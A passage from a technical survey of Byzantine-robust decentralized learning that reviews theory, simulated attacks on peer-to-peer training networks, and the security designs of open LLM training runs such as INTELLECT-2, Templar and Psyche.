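The mixing error can arise without any attacker. Suppose each node in the four-node line gives equal weight to itself and each neighbour, as trimming rules usually do. The columns of the weight matrix then sum to 5/6, 7/6, 7/6 and 5/6, and χ² is 1/36. If the minima are at 0, 0, 0 and 10, small steps lead the nodes to 2 instead of the average, 2.5, because the end nodes have too little influence. IOS avoids this error because its weights W are symmetric.

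Agreement requires r < λ/(8√h), where λ measures how fast W mixes and is at most 1. This condition is very strict. In a complete network with one malicious node, Wu et al.'s bound for IOS meets it only with more than about 9,200 honest nodes, whereas 64 are enough in the later analysis by Gaucher and colleagues. The analysis behind this condition helps explain where the errors come from, but it is not useful for deciding how many attackers a real network can tolerate.

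### Why privacy noise costs robustness

Nodes sometimes add noise deliberately to protect their data. The data stay on each node, but a curious neighbour can sometimes reconstruct training examples from the models it receives. In *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning*, each node clips its gradients, takes a step, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation Cη to every parameter before sending the model.

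This noise has mean zero, and without attackers it does no lasting harm. If the nodes use proper averaging and clipping shortens no gradient, the error still vanishes at a rate of (ln k)/k after k rounds. With malicious nodes and a robust rule, *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* proves an error floor of order

(r² + χ²)(φ² + C²) + (G − τ)²,

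where φ is the smaller of τ and G, and the last term applies only if τ is below G. The robust rule converts part of the noise into lasting error, just as it does with gradient noise. The full theorem also multiplies C² by the number of parameters.

The paper's tests use a simple digit classifier with 7,840 weights, τ = 1, and 50,000 rounds. The parameter ε measures the strength of the privacy guarantee. Changing one training example can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a failure probability of 1 in 10,000.

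| Noise level C | ε | e^ε | Typical noise length, relative to the longest possible gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.72 | 112 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 3.04 | 21 | 27 |
| 0.4 | 2.24 | 9 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 6 | 44 |

Even at the weakest setting, the noise in a fresh message is about 18 times as long as the step it is meant to hide. Honest messages therefore differ mostly by noise, and a robust rule is unlikely to detect a harmful one.

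A more accurate rule loses less. For the paper's random network of ten honest and two malicious nodes, the upper bound on r² + χ² is 2.77 for ClippedGossip, 2.06 for the trimmed mean and 0.11 for IOS. But the theorem guarantees agreement among the honest nodes only when r is below about 0.04, and the bound for IOS shows only that r is at most 0.33. None of the three rules provably meets the condition, so the ranking is plausible but not guaranteed.

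Momentum might help here too. A node could add the noise to its gradients and average them over time before sending anything, since processing already private values reveals nothing more. The paper's method does not do this. Noise can also improve robustness against a weaker attacker who only poisons a few training examples, because it makes the model depend less on any single example.

Spreading the same data over more nodes makes the conflict worse. In a second test with 70 honest nodes, each node holds about a seventh as many examples as before, so each example has more influence on its node's messages. At C = 0.2, ε rises from 4.72 to 53.44, which provides practically no privacy. Restoring the original guarantee would require seven times the noise level, or 49 times the variance.

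## Experiments on small simulated networks

The theorems so far cover the worst case over every attack, while simulations show what happens in particular cases and let an experimenter change one assumption at a time. Most simulations of attacks on peer-to-peer learning are small. One computer simulates all the nodes, usually between 10 and 60, which learn to sort images into ten classes. The images usually come from MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles).

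### Two cliques without an attacker

In 2022, He and colleagues tested robust rules on a network of only honest nodes, arranged in two cliques of ten nodes joined by a single link. The nodes in clique A held only images of the digits 0 to 4, and those in clique B only 5 to 9. If nothing useful crosses the link, the models in clique A can recognise only half the digits, so their accuracy on all ten digits stays at about 50%.

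Training stalled there under three older rules: the trimmed mean, UBAR (under its earlier name, MOZI) and the geometric median, which picks the point with the smallest total distance to the received models. ClippedGossip came closest to plain averaging. The node in clique A with a link to clique B receives nine models from its own clique and one from clique B, which the older rules treat as an outlier. UBAR can also reject it because a model trained on the digits 5 to 9 does badly on a batch of other digits. The cube example showed the same failure in theory. When both cliques held all ten digits, the older rules did well on MNIST because each clique could learn every digit from its own data.

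A second link between the cliques nearly doubles the spectral gap. With plain averaging, the slowest pattern of disagreement then shrinks tenfold in about 79 rounds instead of 148. Plain averaging and ClippedGossip learned faster, as the theory predicts. The three older rules stayed at 50% because they discard whatever arrives over the new link.

He and colleagues also tried bucketing, in which a node sorts the received models into random pairs, averages each pair and applies the robust rule to the averages. Averaging makes a model from the other clique stand out less. Bucketing alone lifted the trimmed mean above 50%, but the geometric median gained only one percentage point and UBAR gained almost nothing. With both bucketing and the second link, all the rules exceeded 50%.

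On CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean and the geometric median failed to bring the two cliques to a common model, even when both cliques had the same kind of data. The average model within each clique was more than 80% accurate, but the average over all 20 nodes was less than 30% accurate. The cliques had settled on different solutions, each good by itself, whose average is poor. This can happen only with non-convex losses. No node uses the overall average, so its low accuracy doesn't mean that any node ended up with a bad model, which is a reason to read reports of "average model accuracy" with care.

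An older experiment, in the UBAR paper, seems to point the other way. Guo and colleagues linked 30 honest nodes at random and varied the probability of a link between any two. Most rules worked at probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, but at 0.6 the median and a trimmed-mean method called BRIDGE did not produce correct models. Guo and colleagues suggest that agreement takes more effort when nodes have more links. But with plain averaging, more links make agreement easier, and a complete network can agree in one round, so the cause is more likely to be those two rules than the network.

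### Connectivity under attack

He and colleagues also used a simulation without any learning to test their claim that the ratio δmax/γ² determines how hard the problem is. Four honest nodes, two holding 0 and two holding 200, tried to agree on an average. The two middle nodes each had a malicious neighbour. The researchers changed the weights on the links to vary the malicious weight from 0.05 to 0.5 and the spectral gap from about 0.000005 to 0.03.

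The malicious nodes used an attack that He and colleagues call dissensus. Each malicious node computes the direction in which the honest neighbours would move its target's value, then sends a value that moves it the opposite way. At strength 1, this exactly cancels the honest neighbours' effect in a plain average, so averaging leaves the target's value unchanged.

ClippedGossip's final error grew almost linearly with δmax/γ². Neither δmax nor 1/γ² alone explained the error as well. The median and the trimmed mean had large errors even when the malicious weight was small and the spectral gap was at its largest.

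The plot supports the ratio as a description of how ClippedGossip behaves, but it is little evidence for or against the theorem, because the bound guarantees progress only when the ratio is below 1/32 and the smallest ratio in the experiment is about 54. The plot also doesn't show that other methods must follow the same pattern. The attack was weak. At a strength of 0.05, it would have cancelled only 5% of the honest pull in a plain average. Much of the remaining error probably comes from slow mixing and from ClippedGossip's clipping of honest values. The nodes also used the ideal clipping radius, which real nodes cannot compute.

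A more demanding comparison appeared at the ICML conference in 2025. Gaucher and colleagues built two cliques of 13 honest nodes and linked every node to eight nodes in the other clique, which gives an algebraic connectivity μ2 of 16. They then varied the number of malicious neighbours per honest node, b, from 1 to 11. The proofs from the section on connectivity give these limits for this network:

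| Method | Condition | Largest b with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | 2b < μ2 | 7 |
| CS+ | 4b < μ2 | 3 |
| ClippedGossip with ideal radius, or discarding the b farthest neighbours | 8b < μ2 | 1 |
| IOS | 8b√26 ≤ μ2 | 0 |

The network is a good choice because the proof of the limit 2b = μ2 uses the same construction. An attack that defeats every method is therefore known to exist on this network once b reaches 8, even though only 8 of a node's 28 neighbours are then malicious.

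The attacks were also stronger than in most earlier tests. In a new one, called spectral heterogeneity, the attackers find the pattern of disagreement that averaging removes most slowly and send each honest node a message that reinforces it. On this network, this pushes the two cliques apart. The attackers searched separately for each honest node for the message length that would cause the largest error in the rule under test. This tuning matters most for rules that discard outliers, because if an attack is too strong, such a rule removes every malicious message and training runs as if there were no attack.

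After 300 rounds on MNIST, the spectral heterogeneity attack had done more damage than the dissensus attack to ClippedGossip, IOS and the rule that discards the farthest neighbours. CS+ was highly resilient. The methods failed in the order of their proved limits, and some failed before b reached the limit that applies to every method. This is probably the closest match between proof and experiment in the field, although each MNIST setting was run only once. A parallel test on plain averaging tasks used six runs. Gaucher and colleagues also ran a test on CIFAR-10, where both attacks changed the training loss but did not always change the accuracy on new images, so an attack that keeps the nodes' models apart can be missed if only accuracy is reported.

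### The number of malicious nodes

Adding malicious nodes to a network usually changes other things too, such as the weights that honest nodes give one another. He and colleagues avoided this in one experiment by keeping 11 honest nodes in two cliques, adding up to three malicious nodes, and adjusting the weights to keep the spectral gap constant. Under a dissensus attack of strength 1.5, ClippedGossip's accuracy fell sharply as the malicious weight rose to its maximum of 1/2. At the highest weights, the average model over all honest nodes did worse than the average within either clique, so the attackers had in effect cut the link between the cliques.

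In a broader test, described in the UBAR paper, Guo and colleagues started with 30 honest nodes, linked each pair with probability 0.4, and added about 3, 13 or 30 malicious nodes to make up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total. They reported the accuracy of the worst honest node, which is a stricter measure than an average.

The attackers sent random noise, flipped the signs of their models, or read the honest models and constructed a harmful one that was hard to distinguish from them. UBAR converged on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in every setting. The other four rules failed against sign-flipping and the third attack when half the nodes were malicious. Under the third attack on CIFAR-10, the median and BRIDGE failed even when only 10% of the nodes were malicious.

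The comparison was somewhat unfair to the older rules. Each honest node assumed that only 40% of its neighbours were honest, whatever the true share. Rules such as Krum, which picks the received model closest to the other models most similar to it, were then set to tolerate as many malicious neighbours as they could, even when only 10% of the nodes were malicious. With that setting, a rule ignores much of the information from honest nodes.

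All honest nodes also drew their data from one distribution, and no node trained alone for comparison. The test therefore shows that UBAR kept bad models out, but not how much the honest nodes gained from each other.

*Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping*, by Sun, Liu and colleagues (CVPR 2024), tests the most extreme shares of malicious nodes. It proposes DFL-Dual, a method for nodes with very different data, but has no convergence theorem. Each node reconstructs rough artificial data from every neighbour's model, groups the neighbours by how similar their models and artificial data are, and keeps the group that most resembles its own model.

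In a network of ten nodes, DFL-Dual kept the success rate of a backdoor attack low when anywhere from 20% to 80% of the nodes were malicious, while the rates for six other methods rose. (A backdoor makes a model misclassify images that contain a chosen mark.) *Supplementary Material for CVPR’2024 Paper* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results for a network with eight malicious nodes and two honest ones. The table shows accuracy under three attacks that aim to ruin the model altogether. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 10%.

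| Attack | MNIST, DFL-Dual | MNIST, best other method | CIFAR-10, DFL-Dual | CIFAR-10, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on wrong labels | 95.97% | 24.83% | 45.08% | 45.13% |
| Models built to pass Krum's test | 95.93% | 68.06% | 44.41% | 10% |
| Training data built to cause large errors | 95.86% | 29.77% | 45.05% | 10% |

DFL-Dual performs much better than the other methods in most cases. The exception is training on wrong labels with CIFAR-10, where a version of Krum that is given the number of malicious neighbours does equally well.

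These results do not contradict the proofs, even though no robust average can tolerate a malicious majority, because a node that trains alone can also withstand any number of attackers. The MNIST figures suggest that cooperation hardly mattered in this test. Plain averaging among ten honest nodes with no attacker reached 95.39% accuracy, slightly less than the two remaining honest nodes reached under attack. On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy fell from 49.96% to about 45%, possibly because the other eight nodes' data was lost. Without results for a node that trains alone, nobody can tell whether the two honest nodes helped each other.

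Sun and colleagues placed the malicious nodes at random, but only in arrangements that left the honest nodes connected. The two honest nodes in the 80% test were therefore always linked to each other.

### The position of malicious nodes

Most experimenters have placed their attackers at random or by hand. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, September 2026) reviewed the tests in seven earlier papers and found no common practice for placing attackers. None of the seven let the attacker choose the most damaging positions for a given network. Two other groups had already studied how to choose positions, but they used rules of thumb, such as corrupting the nodes with the most links.

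Gabrielli and Tolomei compared placing malicious nodes at random with placing them in positions chosen to maximize their influence on the honest nodes during training. Each network had 50 nodes, five of them malicious, and an average of four to five links per node. The nodes trained on MNIST for 30 rounds with identically distributed data, and the honest ones used plain averaging with Metropolis–Hastings weights.

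The experiment used two attacks. In the first, every attacker added the same large vector to its model in every round, and the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the honest nodes lost. In the second, the attackers put a small white square on some of their training images and labeled those images 0. The table shows how often honest models classified images of other digits as 0 when the square was present.

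| Network | Accuracy loss, random positions | Accuracy loss, optimized positions | Backdoor success, random positions | Backdoor success, optimized positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cliques of five, joined in a ring | 18.2 | 21.2 | 38.6% | 44.0% |
| Dragonfly (ten cliques of five with more links between them) | 19.8 | 20.8 | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Scale-free (a few nodes have very many links) | 14.1 | 20.5 | 19.7% | 59.5% |
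| Five loose communities | 16.1 | 21.3 | 27.2% | 64.7% |
| Core-periphery (ten well-linked nodes and 40 outer ones) | 13.1 | 20.8 | 17.0% | 60.6% |
| Geometric (nodes link to others nearby) | 15.2 | 20.6 | 32.3% | 48.9% |

The attackers' positions made little difference in the two networks of cliques, where all nodes have similar numbers of links. They mattered most in the core-periphery network, where moving the attackers from random to optimized positions increased the drop from 13.1 ± 3.7 to 20.8 ± 0.9 points (95% confidence intervals) and more than tripled the success of the backdoor. The figures for random positions are less certain because they come from only five placements per network.

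No simple rule for choosing which nodes to corrupt worked well in every network. Corrupting the nodes with the most links caused a 19.3-point drop in the core-periphery network, nearly as large as with the optimized choice. In the geometric network the drop was 15.3 points, about the same as with a random choice, perhaps because well-linked nodes there tend to be close together and reach the same neighbours. Spreading the attackers apart worked well in the ring of cliques but caused only a 17.1-point drop in the scale-free network.

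These numbers measure how far the effect of a fixed malicious vector spreads in 30 rounds. They can't be used to infer how many attackers a network can tolerate, because under plain averaging an attacker in any position could have done more damage by sending a larger vector.

The result agrees with the proofs, whose conditions refer to malicious weight and the connectivity of the honest subgraph, since both depend on where the malicious nodes are. Gaucher and colleagues had already noted that a network can meet their condition when the malicious nodes are well spread and violate it when an attacker picks the positions. Gabrielli and Tolomei report neither quantity, so it is unclear from their data whether higher malicious weight or poorer honest connectivity did more of the damage.

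### Position and a robust rule

Gabrielli and Tolomei then tested BALANCE, the method in which a node accepts a neighbour's model only if that model is close enough to its own. They used a ring and a random network from the original BALANCE paper, each with 20 nodes, four of them malicious, and compared that paper's positions of the malicious nodes with optimized ones.

Optimizing the attackers' positions raised the backdoor's success rate from 39.2% to 99.8% on the random network and from 16.0% to 82.4% on the ring. The attack, the rule and the number of attackers were the same, so testing only the original positions would have made the rule look far safer than it is. In some cases the backdoor succeeded more often under BALANCE than under plain averaging. Gabrielli and Tolomei suggest that the acceptance test can increase the influence of malicious models that pass it.

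Gabrielli and Tolomei let a node accept models that differed from its own by up to 150% of its own model's length, falling to 91% during training, compared with 30% falling to 11% in the original MNIST experiments. An unrelated model of the same length, at right angles to the node's own, differs from it by 141%, so a node would accept it during roughly the first eighth of training. The comparison between positions is still fair because both used the same threshold, but the 99.8% success rate is only weak evidence of how BALANCE performs with a strict threshold.

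On the ring, the attackers' positions also affect whether the honest nodes stay connected to one another, as most proofs assume. If four attackers sit next to one another on a ring of 20, the 16 honest nodes stay connected and only two of them have a malicious neighbour. If the attackers are evenly spaced, the honest nodes split into four groups of four, and eight of them have a malicious neighbour. Random placement leaves the honest nodes connected only about 0.4% of the time. All nodes had the same kind of data in this experiment, so the separation did not change what they were trying to learn, but it could have if the data had differed between nodes.

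An attacker does less harm when it is not attached to the network's weakest link. He et al. tested two cliques with ten honest nodes in total and two malicious nodes, neither of which was attached to the link between the cliques. This network fails the robustness condition for local filtering. With different data in each clique, the trimmed mean and the geometric median discarded whatever crossed the link, while ClippedGossip brought the cliques to agreement.

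### Beyond the proved limits

ClippedGossip has worked in many settings that its theorem does not cover. He et al. tested it on a network of ten honest nodes with some random links and on a torus of nine, each with two malicious nodes and different data at every node. The reported spectral gaps were 0.084 and 0.131. Even for the larger gap, the theorem allows a malicious weight of only about 0.05%, while a single malicious neighbour in such a small network has a weight well over 10%. ClippedGossip still performed best under every attack tested. The geometric median came second, although it had failed on the two cliques even without an attacker.

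A further test used a ring of five honest nodes, each of which also had two malicious neighbours. Each honest node had three honest models, counting its own, and two malicious ones. The trimmed mean and the geometric median sometimes withstood the attack. When one node got a third malicious neighbour and lost its honest majority, both rules failed for the whole network, but ClippedGossip still worked. A ring of five has μ2 = 1.38, so two malicious neighbours per node already exceed the limit 2b = μ2 that applies to every method.

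UBAR's tests with 50% malicious nodes also exceed that limit. An honest node in those tests has about 12 malicious neighbours on average, which would require μ2, the algebraic connectivity of the honest network, to be above 24. But μ2 cannot exceed about 12, because it is never much larger than the smallest number of honest neighbours that any node has.

The limit concerns *arbitrary* honest values, so neither result refutes it. In the ring test and in UBAR's tests, the honest nodes had identically distributed data and could each have found a good model alone. The tests on the torus and the network with random links are better evidence because their nodes had different data. They suggest that the constant of 32 in the original analysis of ClippedGossip is far too pessimistic for typical attacks. This fits the much milder condition that Gaucher and colleagues later proved for the same rule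 with its ideal radius.

CS+ may also tolerate more malicious neighbours than its theorem guarantees. In the two-clique comparison, the theorem covers up to three, and the tests went up to 11. But no method can be safe on that network when b is 8 or more, so good results in that range would only mean that the attackers had not found the best attack.

### Weak points in the test designs

Most of these experiments keep the honest nodes connected by design. Guo and colleagues build the honest network first and then add the malicious nodes. They say they do this to ensure that their connectivity assumption holds. He and colleagues attach malicious nodes to an honest torus, ring or random network. Gaucher and colleagues fix the honest network in their two-clique tests, and Sun and colleagues exclude arrangements that would disconnect the honest nodes. Such experiments can test how a rule performs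 when the connectivity assumption holds, but not how often it holds.

The effect of this choice depends on the network. In the UBAR experiment, it makes almost no difference if the attackers' positions are random. When a random half of the nodes in a 60-node network are malicious and any two nodes are linked with probability 0.4, the chance that some honest node has no honest neighbour is only about 1 in 90,000. But an attacker who could choose the 30 nodes could take all the neighbours of one honest node, since a typical node has about 24. On a ring, even random positions nearly always break the assumption, as the 0.4% figure shows.

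Many tests also omit the most useful comparison, a node that trains alone. The two-clique test with different digits is informative because it includes this comparison, since a clique that learns nothing from the other cannot exceed 50% accuracy. When all nodes have the same kind of data, or the task is as easy as MNIST, a rule that ignores nearly every message can look very robust.

Sometimes the tested algorithm is not the one in the theorem. Most of ClippedGossip's MNIST experiments used a fixed clipping radius of 1 instead of the ideal radius from its theorem. Gaucher and colleagues tested a version with an adaptive radius, which also has no proof. To make the comparison fairer, they added momentum to IOS, although its original analysis does not include it. These choices are reasonable, but the experiments then support unproven variants rather than the theorems' guarantees.

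The small scale of these experiments is also a problem. The image classifier in the placement study has about 100,000 parameters and was trained for 30 rounds. Sun and colleagues trained for 15 rounds on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10, where their models stayed below about 50% accuracy even without an attack. The cliques in He and colleagues' experiment exceeded 80% on the same dataset. Results on small networks may not carry over to large sparse ones, because connectivity can fall quickly as a network grows. For example, a ring of 1,000 nodes has a spectral gap about 2,500 times smaller than a ring of 20.

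Many results also come from a single run, including those for the default MNIST settings of He and colleagues and the learning experiments of Gaucher and colleagues. Chance is unlikely to explain a jump from 50% to 90% accuracy, but it could explain the ranking of two methods that differ by a few points. The placement study used five runs and gave confidence intervals, which is still uncommon.

Withstanding every tested attack is weak evidence that a method will withstand others. UBAR passed all 18 tested combinations of attack, dataset and share of malicious nodes, but the attack described earlier on a line of four nodes can defeat it. ClippedGossip and IOS did worse once Gaucher and colleagues designed an attack around the pattern of disagreement between nodes that fades most slowly. BALANCE did worse when attackers sent the same kinds of message from better positions in the network.

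## Evidence from working peer-to-peer networks

In a working network, unlike a simulation where the researcher chooses the malicious nodes, nobody knows which nodes are malicious. Nobody can therefore compute the connectivity of the honest subgraph or the malicious weight at a node. Honest nodes can at best work out the worst-case values of these quantities, assuming that at most t nodes are malicious.

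### What honest nodes can check

The vertex connectivity of a network is the smallest number of nodes whose removal splits it. In *Partition Detection in Byzantine Networks*, Bromberg, Decouchant and colleagues (2024) prove that the honest nodes are guaranteed to stay connected, regardless of which t nodes are malicious, if and only if the vertex connectivity exceeds t. A ring has a vertex connectivity of 2, so its honest nodes stay connected if any one node is malicious.

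The NECTAR algorithm lets nodes that don't start with a map of the network test whether t malicious nodes could separate the honest ones. Each node signs a list of its links, the nodes pass these lists on, and each node computes the vertex connectivity of the network the lists describe. Malicious nodes can't invent a link to an honest node, but they can withhold links. NECTAR therefore never reports that the network is safe when malicious nodes do separate the honest ones, but it can wrongly report a risk of separation if the vertex connectivity is below 2t. Even a correct warning means only that some placement of t malicious nodes would separate the honest ones, and the nodes can't tell whether the actual placement does.

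The same map gives a bound on algebraic connectivity. With unit weights, deleting a node lowers μ2 by at most 1, so the honest subgraph's μ2 is at least that of the whole network minus t. Each honest node also has at most t malicious neighbours. The condition for CS+, 4b < μ2, is therefore guaranteed if the whole network's μ2 exceeds 5t. A complete network of 20 nodes meets this test for t = 3, but the eight-node cube fails it even for t = 1.

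The robustness conditions for filtering are harder to check. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) proves that deciding whether a network is r-robust is coNP-complete for r ≥ 2, so there is probably no fast method that works for all networks, even when every link is known. *Determining r- and (r,s)-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2019) offers methods based on integer programming.

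All of these checks take t as given, but no node can measure it. Setting t too low can badly distort a node's average. Suppose a node with the value 5 uses the trimmed mean with b = 1 and receives 2, 4, 7, 1,000 and 1,000. It discards 2 and one of the 1,000s, and the average of the remaining values, including its own, is 254. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that for any assumed number of Byzantine clients, there is a rule that is robust up to that number but has no guarantee beyond it.

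Assuming too many malicious nodes reduces accuracy. For training with a server, *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) suggests assuming the largest number that the rule can tolerate and accepting a larger error. This advice does not apply to sparse networks such as the cube, where the filter itself can prevent honest nodes from reaching agreement.

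### Message delivery in blockchains

Blockchains run some of the largest peer-to-peer networks that have to keep working while some nodes are malicious. In October 2026, Li, Albrecht and colleagues, in *On the Robustness of Gossip Protocols in Modern Blockchains*, compared how messages spread under four designs: random networks like Bitcoin's, Polkadot's grid, Ethereum's GossipSub and Solana's trees. (This is not the Li of BRED.)

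The study simulates these networks, with 50 to 5,000 nodes, because attacking live ones would have put users' money at risk. It used live data only to check the simulator without attackers. The correlation between simulated and observed arrival times was 0.93 for Bitcoin, 0.99 for Polkadot and 0.95 for Ethereum. The simulated delays are therefore realistic, but the live networks' behavior under attack remains untested.

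In most tests, malicious nodes do not forward the messages they receive. The attacker chooses nodes at random or chooses those with the most links, and in some tests it moves from node to node. The main measure is coverage, the largest share of nodes that are honest and receive a message. If 30% of nodes are malicious throughout, coverage can be at most 70%. The table shows the results for random networks of 1,000 nodes with an average of eight links each. The last column is calculated from the other two.

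| Malicious nodes | Coverage | Share of honest nodes reached |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68.2% | 97% |
| 33% | 64.2% | 96% |
| 50% | 35.6% | 71% |

Blockchains of the classical type need just over two thirds of all nodes to approve a block, so they fail in the case shown in the second row. The problem may be minor for learning. About 28 of the 670 honest nodes lose contact, which violates the assumption that the honest subgraph is connected, but the other 642 could still train together on their own shared objective.

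Messages reached almost all honest nodes in random networks with at least 15 links per node. Polkadot's grid, where each node has about 60 links in a network of 1,000, always reached maximum coverage as long as no nodes went offline, but Li and colleagues tested only attacks at random positions. Solana's trees did worst, with coverage falling from 67% in a network of 200 to at most 15% in one of 5,000 when a third of the nodes were malicious. Honest nodes could miss messages even when other paths connected them, because each piece of a message follows one tree and a malicious node near the root cuts off every node below it.

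When GossipSub networks of up to 200 nodes sent one 80-kilobyte message every 100 seconds, coverage fell to nearly 10% without any attacker. GossipSub nodes score their neighbours and drop those that deliver too little. Under the tested settings, fewer than ten messages a second counted as too little, so honest nodes cut each other off. Peer-to-peer learning also sends large messages at long intervals, so a network that used these settings for it could lose its connectivity in the same way.

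Earlier researchers probed Goerli, a live Ethereum test network, and found that many nodes had more than 100 links, although the default target was eight, and a few had up to about 700. Solana's trees can be computed from public records about two days in advance. The placement simulations' assumption that an attacker chooses its positions is therefore realistic.

High message coverage in a blockchain network is only limited evidence that decentralized learning would work on it. A blockchain message needs only one honest path, and signatures protect it on the way. In learning, every node along the path mixes what it receives with other models, so the spectral gap and the malicious weight matter too. In a random network of 1,000 nodes with an average of 15 links each, where 10% of the nodes are malicious and randomly placed, nearly every message should get through. But about 60 honest nodes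 can be expected to have four or more malicious neighbours, which makes 2b at least 8, and about 35 to have seven or fewer honest neighbours, which keeps μ2 at about 7 or below. The network therefore fails the condition 2b < μ2, and no method has a general guarantee when that condition fails.

### Open training runs

Several projects have trained language models over the internet with outside contributors. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run by the company Prime Intellect that used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and receiving rewards. Templar, a project on the Bittensor blockchain, trained a small model from scratch, described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025), and then a much larger one, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026).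 Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes the design of a third system, Psyche.

| | INTELLECT-2 | Templar-1B and Covenant-72B | Psyche (Consilience run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 32 billion | 1.2 billion and 72 billion | 40 billion |
| Who may join | Anyone, to generate answers | Anyone who registers on Bittensor | Approved participants |
| How updates are combined | A trusted cluster computes them | All peers average the same selected updates | All nodes apply the updates they share with one another |
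| How work is checked | Trusted validators recompute parts of it | A validator measures how much each update lowers the loss | Witnesses confirm delivery; checking the content is unsolved |
| What replaces a connected honest subgraph | An honest cluster, validators and relay servers that workers can reach | An honest validator and working cloud storage | A working coordinator on a blockchain, enough honest witnesses and reliable delivery |

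None of these runs has each node average models with its neighbours alone, and all of them use a coordinator or validator for work that such averaging would do. Psyche comes closest, because its nodes send compressed updates directly to one another. But every node is meant to receive everyone's updates, so the copies of the model stay nearly identical.

Two of the teams considered designs closer to peer-to-peer learning and decided against them. An early version of Templar let the peers' models drift apart. Lidin and colleagues found that the validator's score then couldn't distinguish a bad update from a difference between the validator's model and the peer's. For INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues rejected peer-to-peer transfer of the model because it would reveal workers' IP addresses to one another and invite attacks. Workers instead download the model from trusted relay servers.

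In INTELLECT-2, a trusted cluster computes the gradients, while workers produce the model's answers to mathematics and coding problems. Workers submit these answers along with a fingerprint of the model's internal state, which a validator can check up to 100 times faster than the worker can produce the answers. A seed fixes which problems each worker gets, so workers can't pick easy ones. The system expels and fines workers that fail its checks. Workers also run the generated programs and submit the rewards, and the published checks test only whether those rewards lie within set bounds. If nobody recomputes the rewards, a malicious worker could mark wrong answers as right and bias the gradients.

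Templar's validator applies a peer's update to its own copy of the model and measures the change in loss on random data. In the smaller run, it tested five peers per round, and the 15 with the best records each got a weight of 1/15. Peers first scale their updates to the same length so one huge update can't dominate. This resembles clipping, and Lidin and colleagues justify it by assuming that all peers train on identically distributed data. They say scaling greatly reduced the effect of malicious peers but give no figures. They concede that the validator may miss some malicious behaviour and that a bad update can count once before its sender loses influence.

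None of these designs ensures unbiased gradients. Templar's peers may change their settings and the amount of data they use, and the validator rewards whatever lowers the loss. INTELLECT-2 trains on answers generated by a version of the model at least two steps old. In preliminary tests with a smaller model, delays of up to four steps did not slow learning. Covenant-72B compresses updates more than 146-fold. Its scores on standard tests are still broadly comparable to those of LLaMA-2-70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained in data centres on nearly twice as much text. Training at this scale evidently tolerates some gradient bias, but nobody has measured how much these runs had.

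The reports also give no figures for the share of malicious participants, the heterogeneity of honest gradients or the spectral gap of a network. The closest figures come from Covenant-72B, where an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had their updates included. The difference isn't an estimate of the malicious share, because the run accepted at most 20 updates per round, and this cap alone excluded at least 4.4 peers on average. Psyche's Consilience run has also ended, and Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents it as proof that training over ordinary internet connections works at this size. Its participants were approved in advance, so the run did little to test resistance to attackers.

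### Fake identities

A limit on the number of malicious nodes gives little protection if one person can create as many nodes as they like. Suppose a complete network has 100 honest nodes and a method that works as long as fewer than a third of all nodes are malicious. An attacker who registers 50 identities from one computer reaches that limit. NECTAR can't detect this attack because it assumes that nobody can create fake identities. Malicious nodes can confirm links among themselves, so NECTAR would add the fake nodes to its map.

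One remedy is to make each identity expensive, so that the attacker's budget limits the number of malicious nodes. In the Covenant-72B training run, each peer was expected to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 processors, which are expensive data-centre chips. Templar also gives each peer its own training data and checks whether the peer's update improves the model more on those data than on other data. A peer that copies someone else's update, or submits one update under several names, tends to fail this test.

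Templar's payments also discourage peers from splitting their computing power among several identities. Each peer is paid in proportion to the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score. If that difference were proportional to computing power, ten peers with one processor each would together earn a tenth as much as one peer with ten. But this deters only people who want the money. The selected peers all have equal weight in the average, so an attacker who wants to damage the model gains influence with every additional identity that is selected. Lidin and colleagues call their count of 70 participants in Covenant-72B a lower bound because identities can change hands, but one person may also have held several, so the true number could be below 70.

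INTELLECT-2 depends less on how many workers are honest, because its validators check each file of answers separately, so even a thousand fake workers do no harm if they submit correct work. Psyche's approval list keeps fake identities out as long as whoever approves participants can recognize them.

Bittensor requires its validators to deposit tokens, called stake, which they can lose if they cheat. In Templar's first run, the validator with the largest stake chose the peers whose updates counted, so the run relied on that validator being honest rather than on few nodes being malicious. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analysed nearly two years of data from the whole network and found that stake strongly predicted earnings, while performance predicted them only weakly. Participants with large stakes can therefore earn more stake and gain more control over whose work counts.

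Control of the underlying platform matters too. In April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left Bittensor and alleged that a Bittensor co-founder still held authority over the network (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). The co-founder denied having the power to suspend the project's token payments (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*).
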